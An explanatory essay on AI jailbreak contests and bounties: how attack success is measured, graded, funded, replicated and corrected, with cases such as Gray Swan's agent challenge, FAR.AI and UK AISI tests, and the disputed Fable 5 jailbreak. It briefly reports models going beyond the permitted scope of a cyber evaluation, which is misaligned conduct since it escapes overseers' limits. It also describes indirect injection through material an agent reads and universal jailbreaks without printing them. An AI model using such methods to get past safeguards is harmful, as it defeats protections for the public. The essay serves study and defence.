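The agent challenge tested 22 models in 44 simulated situations. In one, a medical clerk's assistant had to avoid revealing another patient's records. Participants won prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being first to break a model. Every model failed at every task at least once. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. Developers can use that comparison to decide which defence to work on first.

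About 3.4% of all attempts in the contest succeeded, but the paper gives an average success rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions. Someone could cite the higher figure to alarm the public or the lower one to reassure it.

To guard against distorted results in the follow-up, Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of aliases, so nobody could target a famous model or one known to be weak. They also removed exact duplicates, but an attack that differed by only a comma still counted as new. One participant contributed all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical successes. For a developer, those 63 attacks amount to one weakness, though a serious one because they worked in 21 situations and on nine models.

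Their data also suggest that developers of stronger models learn very little from attacks that break weak ones. The researchers reran a sample of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. If a contest pays the same for every success, most participants would do better to attack a weaker model like Qwen. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had originally broken.

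Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes. It released only 95 attacks to the public, all of which had broken Qwen and none of which worked on a closed model. Testers can therefore compete to be first without publishing attacks that work on closed models, which is an advantage over competing on social media. But both papers report the number of successful attacks, which doesn't show how many weaknesses the companies later fixed.

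Organisers and sponsors also seek prestige. The 2025 paper calls its contest the largest to date. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes monthly rounds through much of 2026 and a new public bounty that the AI company Reflection is sponsoring with other developers. The report calls this bounty "the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date".

### When a model survives

Before its challenge, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in a private bounty for breaking the same kind of defence. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would get a model to answer ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one.

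The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted. Someone whose jailbreak worked on only some of the questions would have failed, even though the result would have revealed worrying gaps. Another reason to be cautious about the perfect record is that the prototype, as Anthropic acknowledged, refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so it might not have been practical to release.

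For the public challenge, Anthropic used eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight, and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic paid extra prizes to the two who had won neither of the announced prizes, and named all four.

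If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have announced another perfect record. But it had set the closing date in advance, kept to it and published the failure, which makes its earlier success more believable. We still can't tell from the five days how long a real attacker would need. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally respond to attacks as it noticed them.

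### What happened when curl stopped paying

The volunteers behind curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, tried the opposite approach and ended the bug bounty they had run since April 2019. The project announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), on lead developer Daniel Stenberg's blog, that payments would stop on 31 January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's complaint that the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

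Bounties normally pay only for confirmed vulnerabilities, but that may not deter people who use AI to write their reports. Suppose a false report takes five minutes to generate and has a one in 200 chance of winning $1,000. The sender earns an average of $5 for five minutes' work. If each report takes an hour to check, the project spends an average of 200 hours checking reports for each bounty it pays.

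Reports fell at first, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, warned against drawing conclusions because the project had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. Some junk was already arriving through GitHub. *curl security moves again* (2026), on the same blog, describes the move as a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

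The reports then became much better and more numerous. By April, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, put the rate at a little over double that of 2025 and called the quality high. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he wrote that junk was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. ClawdBytes (2026), a secondary summary of his account, puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at about 15% to 16%. If that is right, the team still reads six or seven reports for each real vulnerability, but many of the others describe ordinary bugs that it wants to fix.

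The money may have caused some of the junk, but AI tools were also improving quickly, and the project changed platforms twice within a few weeks. Ending the bounty did not reduce the amount the volunteers had to read.

Exaggeration also continued after curl stopped paying bounties. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg describes a batch of 45 findings from 2026, of which 36 were plain bugs and about five were vulnerabilities. He thought the reports were good but called things vulnerabilities far too readily. Curl's bounties can't explain this, since they had ended. The senders may have wanted credit for finding a vulnerability, or the AI tools may tend to overstate what they find.

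### How instructions change the results

The wording of an organiser's instructions can also influence what testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including their length, whether they gave examples, and whether they defined harm.

The researchers then ran a simulation in which an AI model, following different instructions, attacked other models. They took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three types of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, from a broad category to one specific danger. This gave 45 sets of instructions. The attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each set and tried them on each of five open-weight models, making 22,500 attempts. Another model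 judged the answers, and 20,812 were usable.

| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or specific description of the risk | 18.3%, 16.1% or 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9% or 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7% or 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1% or 18.7% |

All four differences were statistically significant, and the researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the tests with a stronger model as attacker and as target. The differences are averages, however, and naming a specific danger increased the success rate for psychological harm but reduced it for the other two types, perhaps because developers guard most carefully against the best-known physical dangers.

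Feffer and colleagues also compared the effect of the instructions with the effects of other choices. A typical change in the type of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. From a starting success rate of 17%, the first change would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%. The researchers conclude that an exercise's focus matters nearly as much as the model it tests. This is partly unsurprising, because choosing a type of harm means choosing what to test. And all the factors in their statistical model together explained only about a tenth of the variation in results.

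The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence about detail. The researchers deliberately varied the level of detail, but whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, so some other difference between those originals could be responsible. The attackers were also AI models, and human testers may respond differently. They might ignore a definition that an AI attacker treats as a reason to hold back.

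Even so, an organiser who knew these results could make a model look weaker by adding examples, or stronger by adding a careful definition of harm. Readers couldn't detect either choice without seeing the instructions. The study lists incentives as one of its thirteen dimensions but couldn't test them, because prize money and reputation don't motivate an AI attacker.

### What recognition achieves

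None of this research separates the effect of fame from the effect of money. Some defend fame, arguing that it attracts talented people and forces slow developers to act.

The first claim is plausible. Gray Swan's month-long agent challenge had a prize fund of about $86 per participant, so many people must have taken part for other reasons. Anthropic's challenge initially offered no cash prize. For someone without a degree or contacts in the field, a public record of successful attacks may be the best way to get hired.

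Recognition can also reward careful work. DEF CON's organisers handled reports through Bugcrowd, a platform that gives people access to more programmes as their record of accepted reports improves. McGregor and colleagues say that this reputation system helped motivate participants, and they recommend one for future events because it would discourage junk reports. Such a system could also exclude newcomers, who have no record yet, so programmes that use one should keep some places open to them.

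The second claim has more support from software than from AI, where public jailbreaks kept working for months in 2023. A ranking like FAR.AI's leaderboard can still embarrass a slow developer without revealing an exploit, and testers can also become well known for such work.

### Rules for an exercise

Suppose Quince's developer wants a contest that attracts good testers and produces results people can trust. It could publish this notice:

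> We want to know how often Quince 4 gives harmful chemical advice to people who try to get past its safeguards. The contest runs from 1 to 28 May. An outside judge already has our ten categories of request, the instructions and the grading rules, and will publish them afterwards without the dangerous details. The judge will run every jailbreak 50 times. We score each technique once, by how many categories it works in and how often. Everyone who finds it independently gets credit. We pay half the prize when the judge confirms a jailbreak, and the other half when a repair passes the judge's tests or after 60 days, whichever comes first. On 1 September the judge will publish the winners' names and all the results, including categories where nobody succeeded. Quince's developer is paying for the contest and the judge.

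The best-supported rule is to settle the question and the instructions beforehand. The framing study suggests that wording affects the results, and Anthropic's private bounty shows how much depends on the definition of success. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues lists questions for organisers to answer. They cover which version of the model is under test, what would count as success, why each tester is on the team, who will see the report, and who is responsible for repairs. If publishing the exact instructions would be dangerous, the organiser can describe their length and level of detail and say whether they include examples.

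There is also fairly good evidence for scoring reproducibility and coverage, because Gray Swan's follow-up found that many attacks failed on a second run and that one person could produce dozens of near-copies. In this invented case, two testers enter the Quince contest with one technique each:

| | Successful attacks sent in | Categories | Success rate when repeated | Categories × success rate |
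|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 60 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Second tester | 6 | 6 | 70% | 4.2 |

The first tester wins easily if the contest counts successes, but the second wins under the notice's rules. This scoring could still undervalue a jailbreak that works in only one very dangerous category, such as nerve agents. The judge would need to give the most dangerous categories more weight, and to set those weights before the contest as well.

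The DEF CON experience supports paying for confirmed, systematic flaws rather than single successes. It offers less support for withholding money until a repair, since the panel paid as soon as it accepted a report. Withholding would also make the finder's payment depend on a repair the finder doesn't control, and a developer could save money by never making it. Under the notice, the second half of the prize is therefore due after 60 days, whether or not the developer has made the repair. The tester could earn a further bonus for trying to break the repaired model.

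No contest described here tested the effect of crediting duplicate reports. The argument for crediting them is that a tester who could lose all credit to someone an hour faster will rush the report. Duplicates are also informative, because if several people find the same jailbreak within a week, attackers can probably find it too.

If a developer keeps duplicate reports, it can also use them to estimate roughly how many jailbreaks nobody has found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Suppose one team finds 20 jailbreaks and another, working separately, finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's jailbreaks, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be roughly 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. If they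 had only one in common, the estimated total would be 300. The true total is likely to be higher than estimated, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

Duplicate reports of a flaw should earn credit but no additional prize money. If programs paid for duplicates, a tester could collect twice by passing her jailbreak to a friend or opening another account.

Delaying public credit until the model is repaired is also supported only by argument. Testers will accept a delay more readily if they can prove later that they were first. A tester can add random text to her report, run it through a standard program that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and post the fingerprint publicly. The random text stops people from working out the report by guessing its contents and checking them against the fingerprint. When the embargo ends, she publishes a version of the report that is safe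 to share, and a judge confirms that the original matches the fingerprint. The delay needs a fixed end, or a developer could postpone her credit indefinitely by never repairing the model.

A catchy name gives a finding publicity that may have little to do with its severity. It can also reveal the method. The name "adversarial poetry", for example, gives away most of the idea, which would be a problem during an embargo. CERT/CC's Vulnonym project gives software vulnerabilities neutral names. It is unclear whether such names lead to calmer decisions, and catchy names can help warnings spread. Technicians around the world could warn each other about Log4Shell partly because the name was easy to remember. A sensible compromise is to use a neutral name until the flaw is fixed and let people call it what they like afterwards.

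Publishing unsuccessful tests prevents another distortion. If 20 groups attack a model and only the one that succeeds publishes, readers can't tell whether the model breaks easily or took 20 groups to break. Developers will be happy to publish failed attacks, so the results should include the hours spent, the model version and the definition of success. Anthropic published most of these details for its private bounty, which is why outsiders could criticise the bounty.

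Readers also need to know who paid. AI developers helped to sponsor Gray Swan's follow-up contest and design its tasks. The resulting paper, by Dziemian and colleagues, has co-authors who work at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models did notably well, but none from Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. This doesn't make the ranking wrong. Hiding the models' names protected it from participants' preferences, but couldn't prevent a sponsor from suggesting tasks that its own model handles well. The paper lists the affiliations and describes the sponsorship, so readers can take both into account.

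## How can a claim about an AI vulnerability be checked?

Knowing who paid for a test helps readers decide how far to trust it, but to check the result they need to know what the testers did. The claim "I jailbroke Quince 4" is too vague to check, because it could mean that the model once wrote a rude word or that it wrote usable weapons instructions every time.

### What the finder should state

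| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model and its version | Two versions can share a name |
| The access route and settings | A website and a programming interface may have different safeguards |
| The date | The developer may have changed the model since |
| The number of attempts | One success in two tries looks the same as one in 2,000 |
| The number of successes, and what counted as one | A vague answer may pass for a dangerous one |
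| Who judged the answers | A grader who hopes for a success may be too generous |
| What the model gives without the technique, and what a rival gives | The technique may add nothing |

None of these details gives away the exploit. In the earlier invented example, the researcher announced that a change of writing style had got Quince 4 to answer 31 of 40 requests for harmful chemical advice. She could add this without helping an attacker:

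> I used the version that Quince's programming interface listed as 4.0.2, with default settings. I picked the style after trying six others on 20 different requests. I sent each of the 40 requests once in that style and once in plain prose, and Quince answered one of the plain ones. Two chemists graded the answers without seeing the prompts, and disagreed about three. They thought 22 of the 31 were no more useful than an older public model's answers to the plain requests.

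The last sentence makes her finding less impressive, since only nine answers gave an attacker anything new. The number of attempts also shows how precise her measured success rate of 78% is. With only 40 requests, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 62% to 88%.

### Which model answered?

Even the version of the model that was tested can be hard to establish. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but people who used the model through ChatGPT Work or the coding tool Codex still got the July version. OpenAI distinguishes the two by month of release, and anyone who reports a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol should also state the month.

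Claims about Fable 5 were harder to check because a request that its classifiers flagged might go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Before the suspension, even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered them, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A tester could have honestly reported an alarming answer from Opus 4.8 as a jailbreak of Fable. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had also secretly limited Fable's use for AI research, but had withdrawn that policy by the day after the launch. Since Fable's return, Anthropic has promised to notify users when it blocks a request and passes it to Opus 4.8.

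Test results also depend on the model's settings. Timm and colleagues ran most models at a high reasoning level because a model that thinks for longer is usually harder to jailbreak. Someone who tests one of these models at a lower level may find jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues did not.

The largest differences can come from the safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives three results for one universal jailbreak, which OpenAI found by automated search and tried on a set of security tasks. The jailbroken model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 83% of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10% with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI improved them. A writer who quoted only one of these figures could make the model look either unprotected or completely secure.

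### Useless answers that count as successes

A model can stop refusing without giving any useful help, so a grader who looks only for refusals will count useless answers as successes. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that common grading methods overstated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because jailbreaks tended to make models less capable as well as more compliant.

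This loss of ability, which researchers call the "jailbreak tax", may be disappearing. Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the tax vanishes as models become more capable. OpenAI's result is consistent with this, since the jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks without blocking, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model. Developers therefore have less reason than in 2024 to assume that a jailbreak's output is useless, but testers still have to check it.

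FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how much work good grading takes. Its software counted an answer as a success only if the answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content on a checklist. Members of FAR.AI's red team then graded 600 answers by hand to test the software. The software had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

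Errors of that size can make a model look more or less vulnerable than it is. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts on each of two models. None succeed on the first model, and half succeed on the second. Software with FAR.AI's error rates would report success rates of about 2% and 39%. The 23 false successes on the first model would look like a discovery, so someone has to read them. These errors affect FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks less, because a jailbreak must succeed on 54 of 72 requests to be counted, and stray errors will rarely add up to that many.

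People also make grading mistakes. The human graders first marked five of 100 answers from GPT-5.5 as successful jailbreaks. When reviewers graded those five again without seeing the earlier verdicts, they judged that none was a successful jailbreak. FAR.AI rechecked only the 84 answers on which people and software had disagreed, so it would not have caught any mistake that both had made.

The graders were also experts in jailbreaking rather than in chemistry or biology, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. An answer could pass if it was specific enough for a specialist to assess, so a detailed procedure might have passed even if it would never work. The checklists came from the answers of another jailbroken model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an answer that repeated that model's mistakes may have scored well. FAR.AI's figures are good evidence that safeguards failed, but much weaker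 evidence of how dangerous the answers were.

### The best of many tries

A tester can exaggerate a result by trying many techniques and reporting only the best. Suppose she tries 200 techniques on ten requests each, and every technique really works 10% of the time. There is a 92% chance that at least one will succeed on four or more requests by luck. If she reports only that technique, readers will think it works at least 40% of the time.

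She can avoid this by retesting the winning technique on requests she didn't use to choose it, and by reporting how many techniques she tried. FAR.AI ran its second round on 24 new requests per domain partly for this reason.

She can also repeat the same request until it works. With ten tries per request, a success rate of 5% per attempt becomes 40% per request, so she has to say which rate she is reporting. She should also try each plain request, without the jailbreak, ten times. FAR.AI did this and counted a request as answered if any of the ten tries succeeded.

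Some percentages count the models that were broken rather than the attempts that succeeded. The summary of Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives a "100% jailbreak success rate across frontier models". It also says that safety improvements have made attacks significantly harder, so the 100% presumably means that his team eventually broke every model it tested.

### Claims that a model is safe

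Developers who claim that a safeguard works should give the same details. The "over 99%" figure that Anthropic gives for its new classifier would be easier to assess if the company had also said how many cases it tried and how they differed. A tester who sees no failures needs at least 299 independent attempts to be 95% confident that a classifier blocks more than 99% of them. Even then, the result covers only attempts like hers, and attackers will try others. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

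OpenAI reports that the system monitoring GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples. Outsiders can compare these figures with later results, which makes them more useful than the description of Fable's safeguards as "extraordinarily strong", even though they are less flattering.

A long run of failed attacks puts an upper limit on the likely success rate of attacks of the same kind. If each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.2%, the chance that 1,500 attacks all fail is about 5%, so a tester who sees no success in 1,500 independent attempts can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.2%. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this limit.

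None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol was a universal jailbreak. All 1,500 can be used to calculate an upper limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks only if the same random process produced them. For the 1,000 random attacks alone, the limit is about 0.3%.

FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The test therefore can't rule out hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks among those combinations, and it sets no upper limit on the number that could be built in other ways.

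### Why FAR.AI found nothing and the UK found jailbreaks

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built its attacks differently. According to OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI had reason to prefer a better result, which makes its account easier to believe.

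| | FAR.AI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,500, fixed in advance | Developed by testers with immediate feedback |
| What the testers could see | The model's answers | Also the safeguards' verdicts, the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy |
| Tasks | Written answers to harmful requests | Also long tasks that the model carried out itself |
| Date | The week of 13 July 2026 | Before OpenAI published its system card on 9 July |
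| Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 | None in Sol | Some in every round |

Both results can be true. FAR.AI showed that low-effort, fixed combinations of mostly public techniques failed against the released model. UK AISI showed that skilled people could get past the safeguards if they could see how the safeguards responded, which real attackers can't do. OpenAI had also worked to reproduce and block UK AISI's jailbreaks by launch, so FAR.AI tested a system that had already benefited from that work. That work probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because UK AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

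The word "universal" is also confusing because it is used in two ways. FAR.AI counts answers to separate requests against a 75% threshold, while Davies, who works at UK AISI, uses the word for a jailbreak that lets someone carry out harmful processes requiring many exchanges with the model. A jailbreak might therefore meet FAR.AI's threshold but fail halfway through a long task, or work well on long hacking tasks but on too few of FAR.AI's questions.

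The same contrast appeared with the previous model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. FAR.AI also searched GPT-5.5 but found no universal jailbreak.

Neither test shows how long a skilled attacker with an ordinary account would need to succeed, which is probably what a hospital choosing a model would most like to know. To find out, someone would have to give skilled testers ordinary accounts, let them adapt their attacks, and record the hours each tester spent, including those who failed.

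### Pliny's claim against Fable 5

Many of these problems arose in a public dispute in June 2026. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed its safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted several screenshots as evidence and claimed to have obtained useful information on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives.

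Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a real jailbreak. It said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its view, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious dangers. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent use had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get truly dangerous content.

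The public evidence couldn't settle whether Pliny had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. A screenshot doesn't prove which model answered, how many tries it took or whether a specialist would learn anything from the answer. Pliny might have mistaken answers from Opus 4.8 for Fable's. But outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's denial either. The company could have identified the screenshots that came from another model and named public sources for the rest, with little risk if the information was as harmless as it claimed. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) found no independent verification of either side's claims.

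The two sides may also have meant different things by "jailbreak". Daily Security Review explains that developers tend to reserve the word for a complete and reliable defeat of every safeguard, while researchers often use it for any method that produces restricted output. Refusal training is one of the safeguards, so if Fable did write the answers, Pliny had a jailbreak in the broader sense, though it may not have provided any capability gain.

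Later tests don't help much. FAR.AI tested Fable in July, after Anthropic had added a new classifier. 0DIN (2026) counted 11 "working jailbreaks" in Fable before the suspension, compared with 91 in Opus 4.8. Since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Opus 4.8, the two organisations were evidently counting different things. 0DIN also acknowledges that the suspension cut its tests short, so Fable's lower count may partly reflect less testing.

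Secondary accounts have made the dispute harder to follow. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) treated the bypass as an established fact. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was about the software vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, as 9to5Google correctly reported, but others have applied it to Pliny's claim, although it isn't evidence about Pliny's answers on chemistry. 0DIN names Pliny's post as the immediate cause of the suspension, whereas Anthropic says the government acted after learning of Amazon's report.

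### Who could repeat a secret test?

When the evidence is too dangerous to publish, a trusted replicator can repeat the test in private. The replicator receives the exploit in confidence, tries it on requests that neither the finder nor the developer chose, asks specialists to grade the answers, and publishes how many answers received each grade. The finder should contact the replicator and the developer at the same time, before a repair makes the test impossible to repeat.

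Reading the evidence is a weaker check than repeating the test. Katie Moussouris could comment on Amazon's technique because, according to the Washington Examiner, Anthropic had shared the report with her. Her review was valuable, but her access depended on Anthropic, the company under criticism.

FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers, who must give their name, organisation and intended use. One of them could check its results, although FAR.AI decides who gets access. FAR.AI also sent the report to AI companies for factual corrections before publication. This review can catch errors, but a company has little reason to point out a mistake that makes its model look good.

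UK AISI is a strong candidate to check claims about cyber jailbreaks, because it already tests safeguards and has specialist staff. But it relies on developers for much of its special access, so it should have a right to publish its conclusions even if they embarrass a company. The American institute CAISI could do similar work. It should preferably publish its conclusions in its own words, since the public learned CAISI's opinion of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic.

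Checking claims about biological risks requires people with expertise in biology. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, staff with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics assessed the model's answers by hand. They found that the answers occasionally included potentially hazardous information when the model ran without the outer layer of safeguards. FAR.AI's graders, who were not biologists, would have struggled to judge whether the information was hazardous.

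A replicator's agreement with the developer should also cover the data the developer stores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators did not run their private prompts on Fable because Anthropic would store the prompts for 30 days.

Cyber tests also need secure facilities. According to OpenAI, UK AISI told it on 3 August 2026 that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a routine cyber evaluation. UK AISI had identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. On 1 October, UK AISI described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained. A smaller organisation that wants to repeat dangerous tests should have to show that it can contain the models it runs. OpenAI plans to bring national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers together to improve how they conduct such tests.

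There are too few qualified replicators to check every jailbreak, and most claims don't need their attention. If a technique works only on mild requests, the finder can publish it after the vulnerability is fixed and let anyone with a suitable model try it. Replicators should spend their time on claims that could lead a developer to withdraw a model or a government to restrict it, and on safety claims that customers rely on for dangerous uses.

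## How should a published claim be corrected or withdrawn?

Discovering that a published claim is false helps only the people who hear about it. If a researcher wrongly reports that Quince 4 gives out weapons advice, a hospital may stop using a safe product. If Quince's developer wrongly announces that it has fixed a flaw, the hospital may rely on a safeguard that doesn't work. Either claim can keep circulating in news articles and other people's papers long after its author learns that it is false.

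### Corrections, disputes, withdrawals and old claims

| Notice | When it fits | How readers should treat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Part of the claim was wrong, but the main finding stands | Use the corrected version |
| Dispute | Informed people disagree, and the evidence doesn't settle it | Read both sides before acting |
| Withdrawal | The main claim was wrong, or the evidence can't support it | Stop relying on it |
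| Out of date | The claim was true, but the model or its rivals have changed | Quote it only with its date |

The poetry study described earlier could use a correction, because its introduction reports an increase of up to threefold, but its table shows an average of about fivefold. Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 remains in dispute because outsiders couldn't check either side's account. The success rates that Shen and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5 in 2023 are simply old.

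People sometimes have a reason to mislabel a change to a published claim. A developer that has just repaired its model, Quince 4, might ask the finder to withdraw her report, because a withdrawal would look like an admission of error. But Quince 4 did answer 31 of 40 requests on 3 March, so she should add the date of the repair and leave the result unchanged. A researcher whose result was wrong from the start may prefer to call it out of date, as if the model had changed.

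### Disputed and rejected CVE records

The CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities has the most detailed rules for handling mistakes. Its numbers come from numbering authorities, which are often the vendors themselves. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, an authority that can't decide whether something is a vulnerability should generally give it a number anyway, so that people can discuss it. Some records will therefore be wrong, and anyone may dispute them.

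The CVE Program (2022) set out how to dispute a record in a policy that it replaced in July 2025, according to the version list in VulDB's *CNA Rules*. Under the 2022 policy, the objector sent written reasons to the authority responsible for the record. The authority had three business days to acknowledge the objection and five more to decide, though it could ask for extra time. If the objector didn't accept the decision, the dispute went up through the bodies that supervise the authorities. A final council could take the case, and nobody could appeal its ruling.

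If the authority refused to change the record despite a valid objection, another authority added a "disputed" tag and the reasons. Under the current rules, programme members must show both wherever they display the record. Board members explain in *CVE Records States and Tags*, a CVE Program podcast episode, that the tag can be temporary or indefinite.

Some disputes concern whether a real bug matters. *A CVE dispute*, a post on Stenberg's blog, describes a fault in how curl matched security certificates to website names. The team fixed it on 8 December 2025 and then debated whether it deserved a CVE number, since it involved a kind of name that hardly anyone uses. Under the 2022 policy, a patch didn't prove that a vulnerability had existed. This rule is sensible because vendors would otherwise have a reason not to fix harmless bugs.

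An authority may reject a published CVE record if there was never a vulnerability, the record duplicates another, or it has the wrong number, but it must explain why. The number stays on the list so that users know it is invalid, according to the *Vulnerability Status* page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Suppose a hospital's technicians find a CVE number in last year's security report. If the number had been removed from the list, they couldn't tell a rejected record from a typing error, and if someone had reused it for another vulnerability, they might patch the wrong machine.

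Rejection can also be reversed. The CVE Program (2017) announced that from 17 July 2017 a rejected CVE number could return to another state, and warned that some users might be treating rejection as permanent. Software that permanently deletes rejected numbers could miss a vulnerability whose number is reinstated.

The catalogue preserves the number better than it preserves the claim. According to Debian's *cve-reject*, the manual page for a tool that manages these records, rejecting a published record removes the data that the authority and others had supplied. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, points out in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) that the records have no easily visible history. He had to reconstruct it from the change log of a public repository. His counts, from 7 January 2026, show how rarely a published record gets this far:

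| Year in the CVE number | All records | Still disputed | Rejected after a dispute | Rejected after publication without a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 | 69 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 | 108 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 | 85 |

For 2025, authorities rejected 103 records after publication, or about 0.25%. Of the 138 records marked as disputed, 120 (87%) had not been rejected. The share was similar for 2023, but only 56% for 2024. The most recently disputed records had also had the least time to be rejected.

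Beardsley offers two plausible explanations for the low numbers. Most records may be basically correct, or the process may be so laborious that people object only when a record really annoys them. His counts can't distinguish between these explanations. Members of the CVE Board have acknowledged that the programme still has trouble with permanently disputed records.

This process will rarely help with jailbreaks, because few will get a CVE number. Under the current rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique normally shouldn't count as a vulnerability. The rules make exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific vulnerabilities in an implementation. An AI developer's classifier seems to be an imperfect detector. A finder could argue that a universal jailbreak shows the classifier to be fundamentally ineffective, but the developer would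 probably disagree.

A register for jailbreaks could still borrow from the catalogue by keeping a permanent number for each claim, along with its status and the reasons for any change. It could also adopt a suggestion from the CVE Board's meeting of 29 October 2025, where members discussed a growing number of poor or unconfirmed reports, some written with the help of AI. The suggestion was to show whether anyone had validated a report separately from whether anyone disputed it. Most jailbreak claims need that distinction because nobody has checked them, so nobody has had grounds to dispute them.

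### Retractions in journals

Journals usually leave the faulty article visible to readers. According to Scholastica, a publishing software company, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, recommends a banner on the article and a separate notice explaining the change, with the two linked to each other. The notice should also state whether it is a correction, a retraction or something else.

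An editor's choice among these depends on how much of the article is still sound. JAMS's *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions* recommends a correction if the main findings are still reliable and only a small part is wrong. If the evidence is inconclusive or an investigation is under way, the editor can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers without deciding the case.

COPE updated its retraction guidelines in August 2025. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, attributed this partly to a rise in retractions and to complaints about how long they took, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. COPE also issued separate guidance on expressions of concern. Science Editor considers the new guidance especially useful for older articles whose original data may no longer exist.

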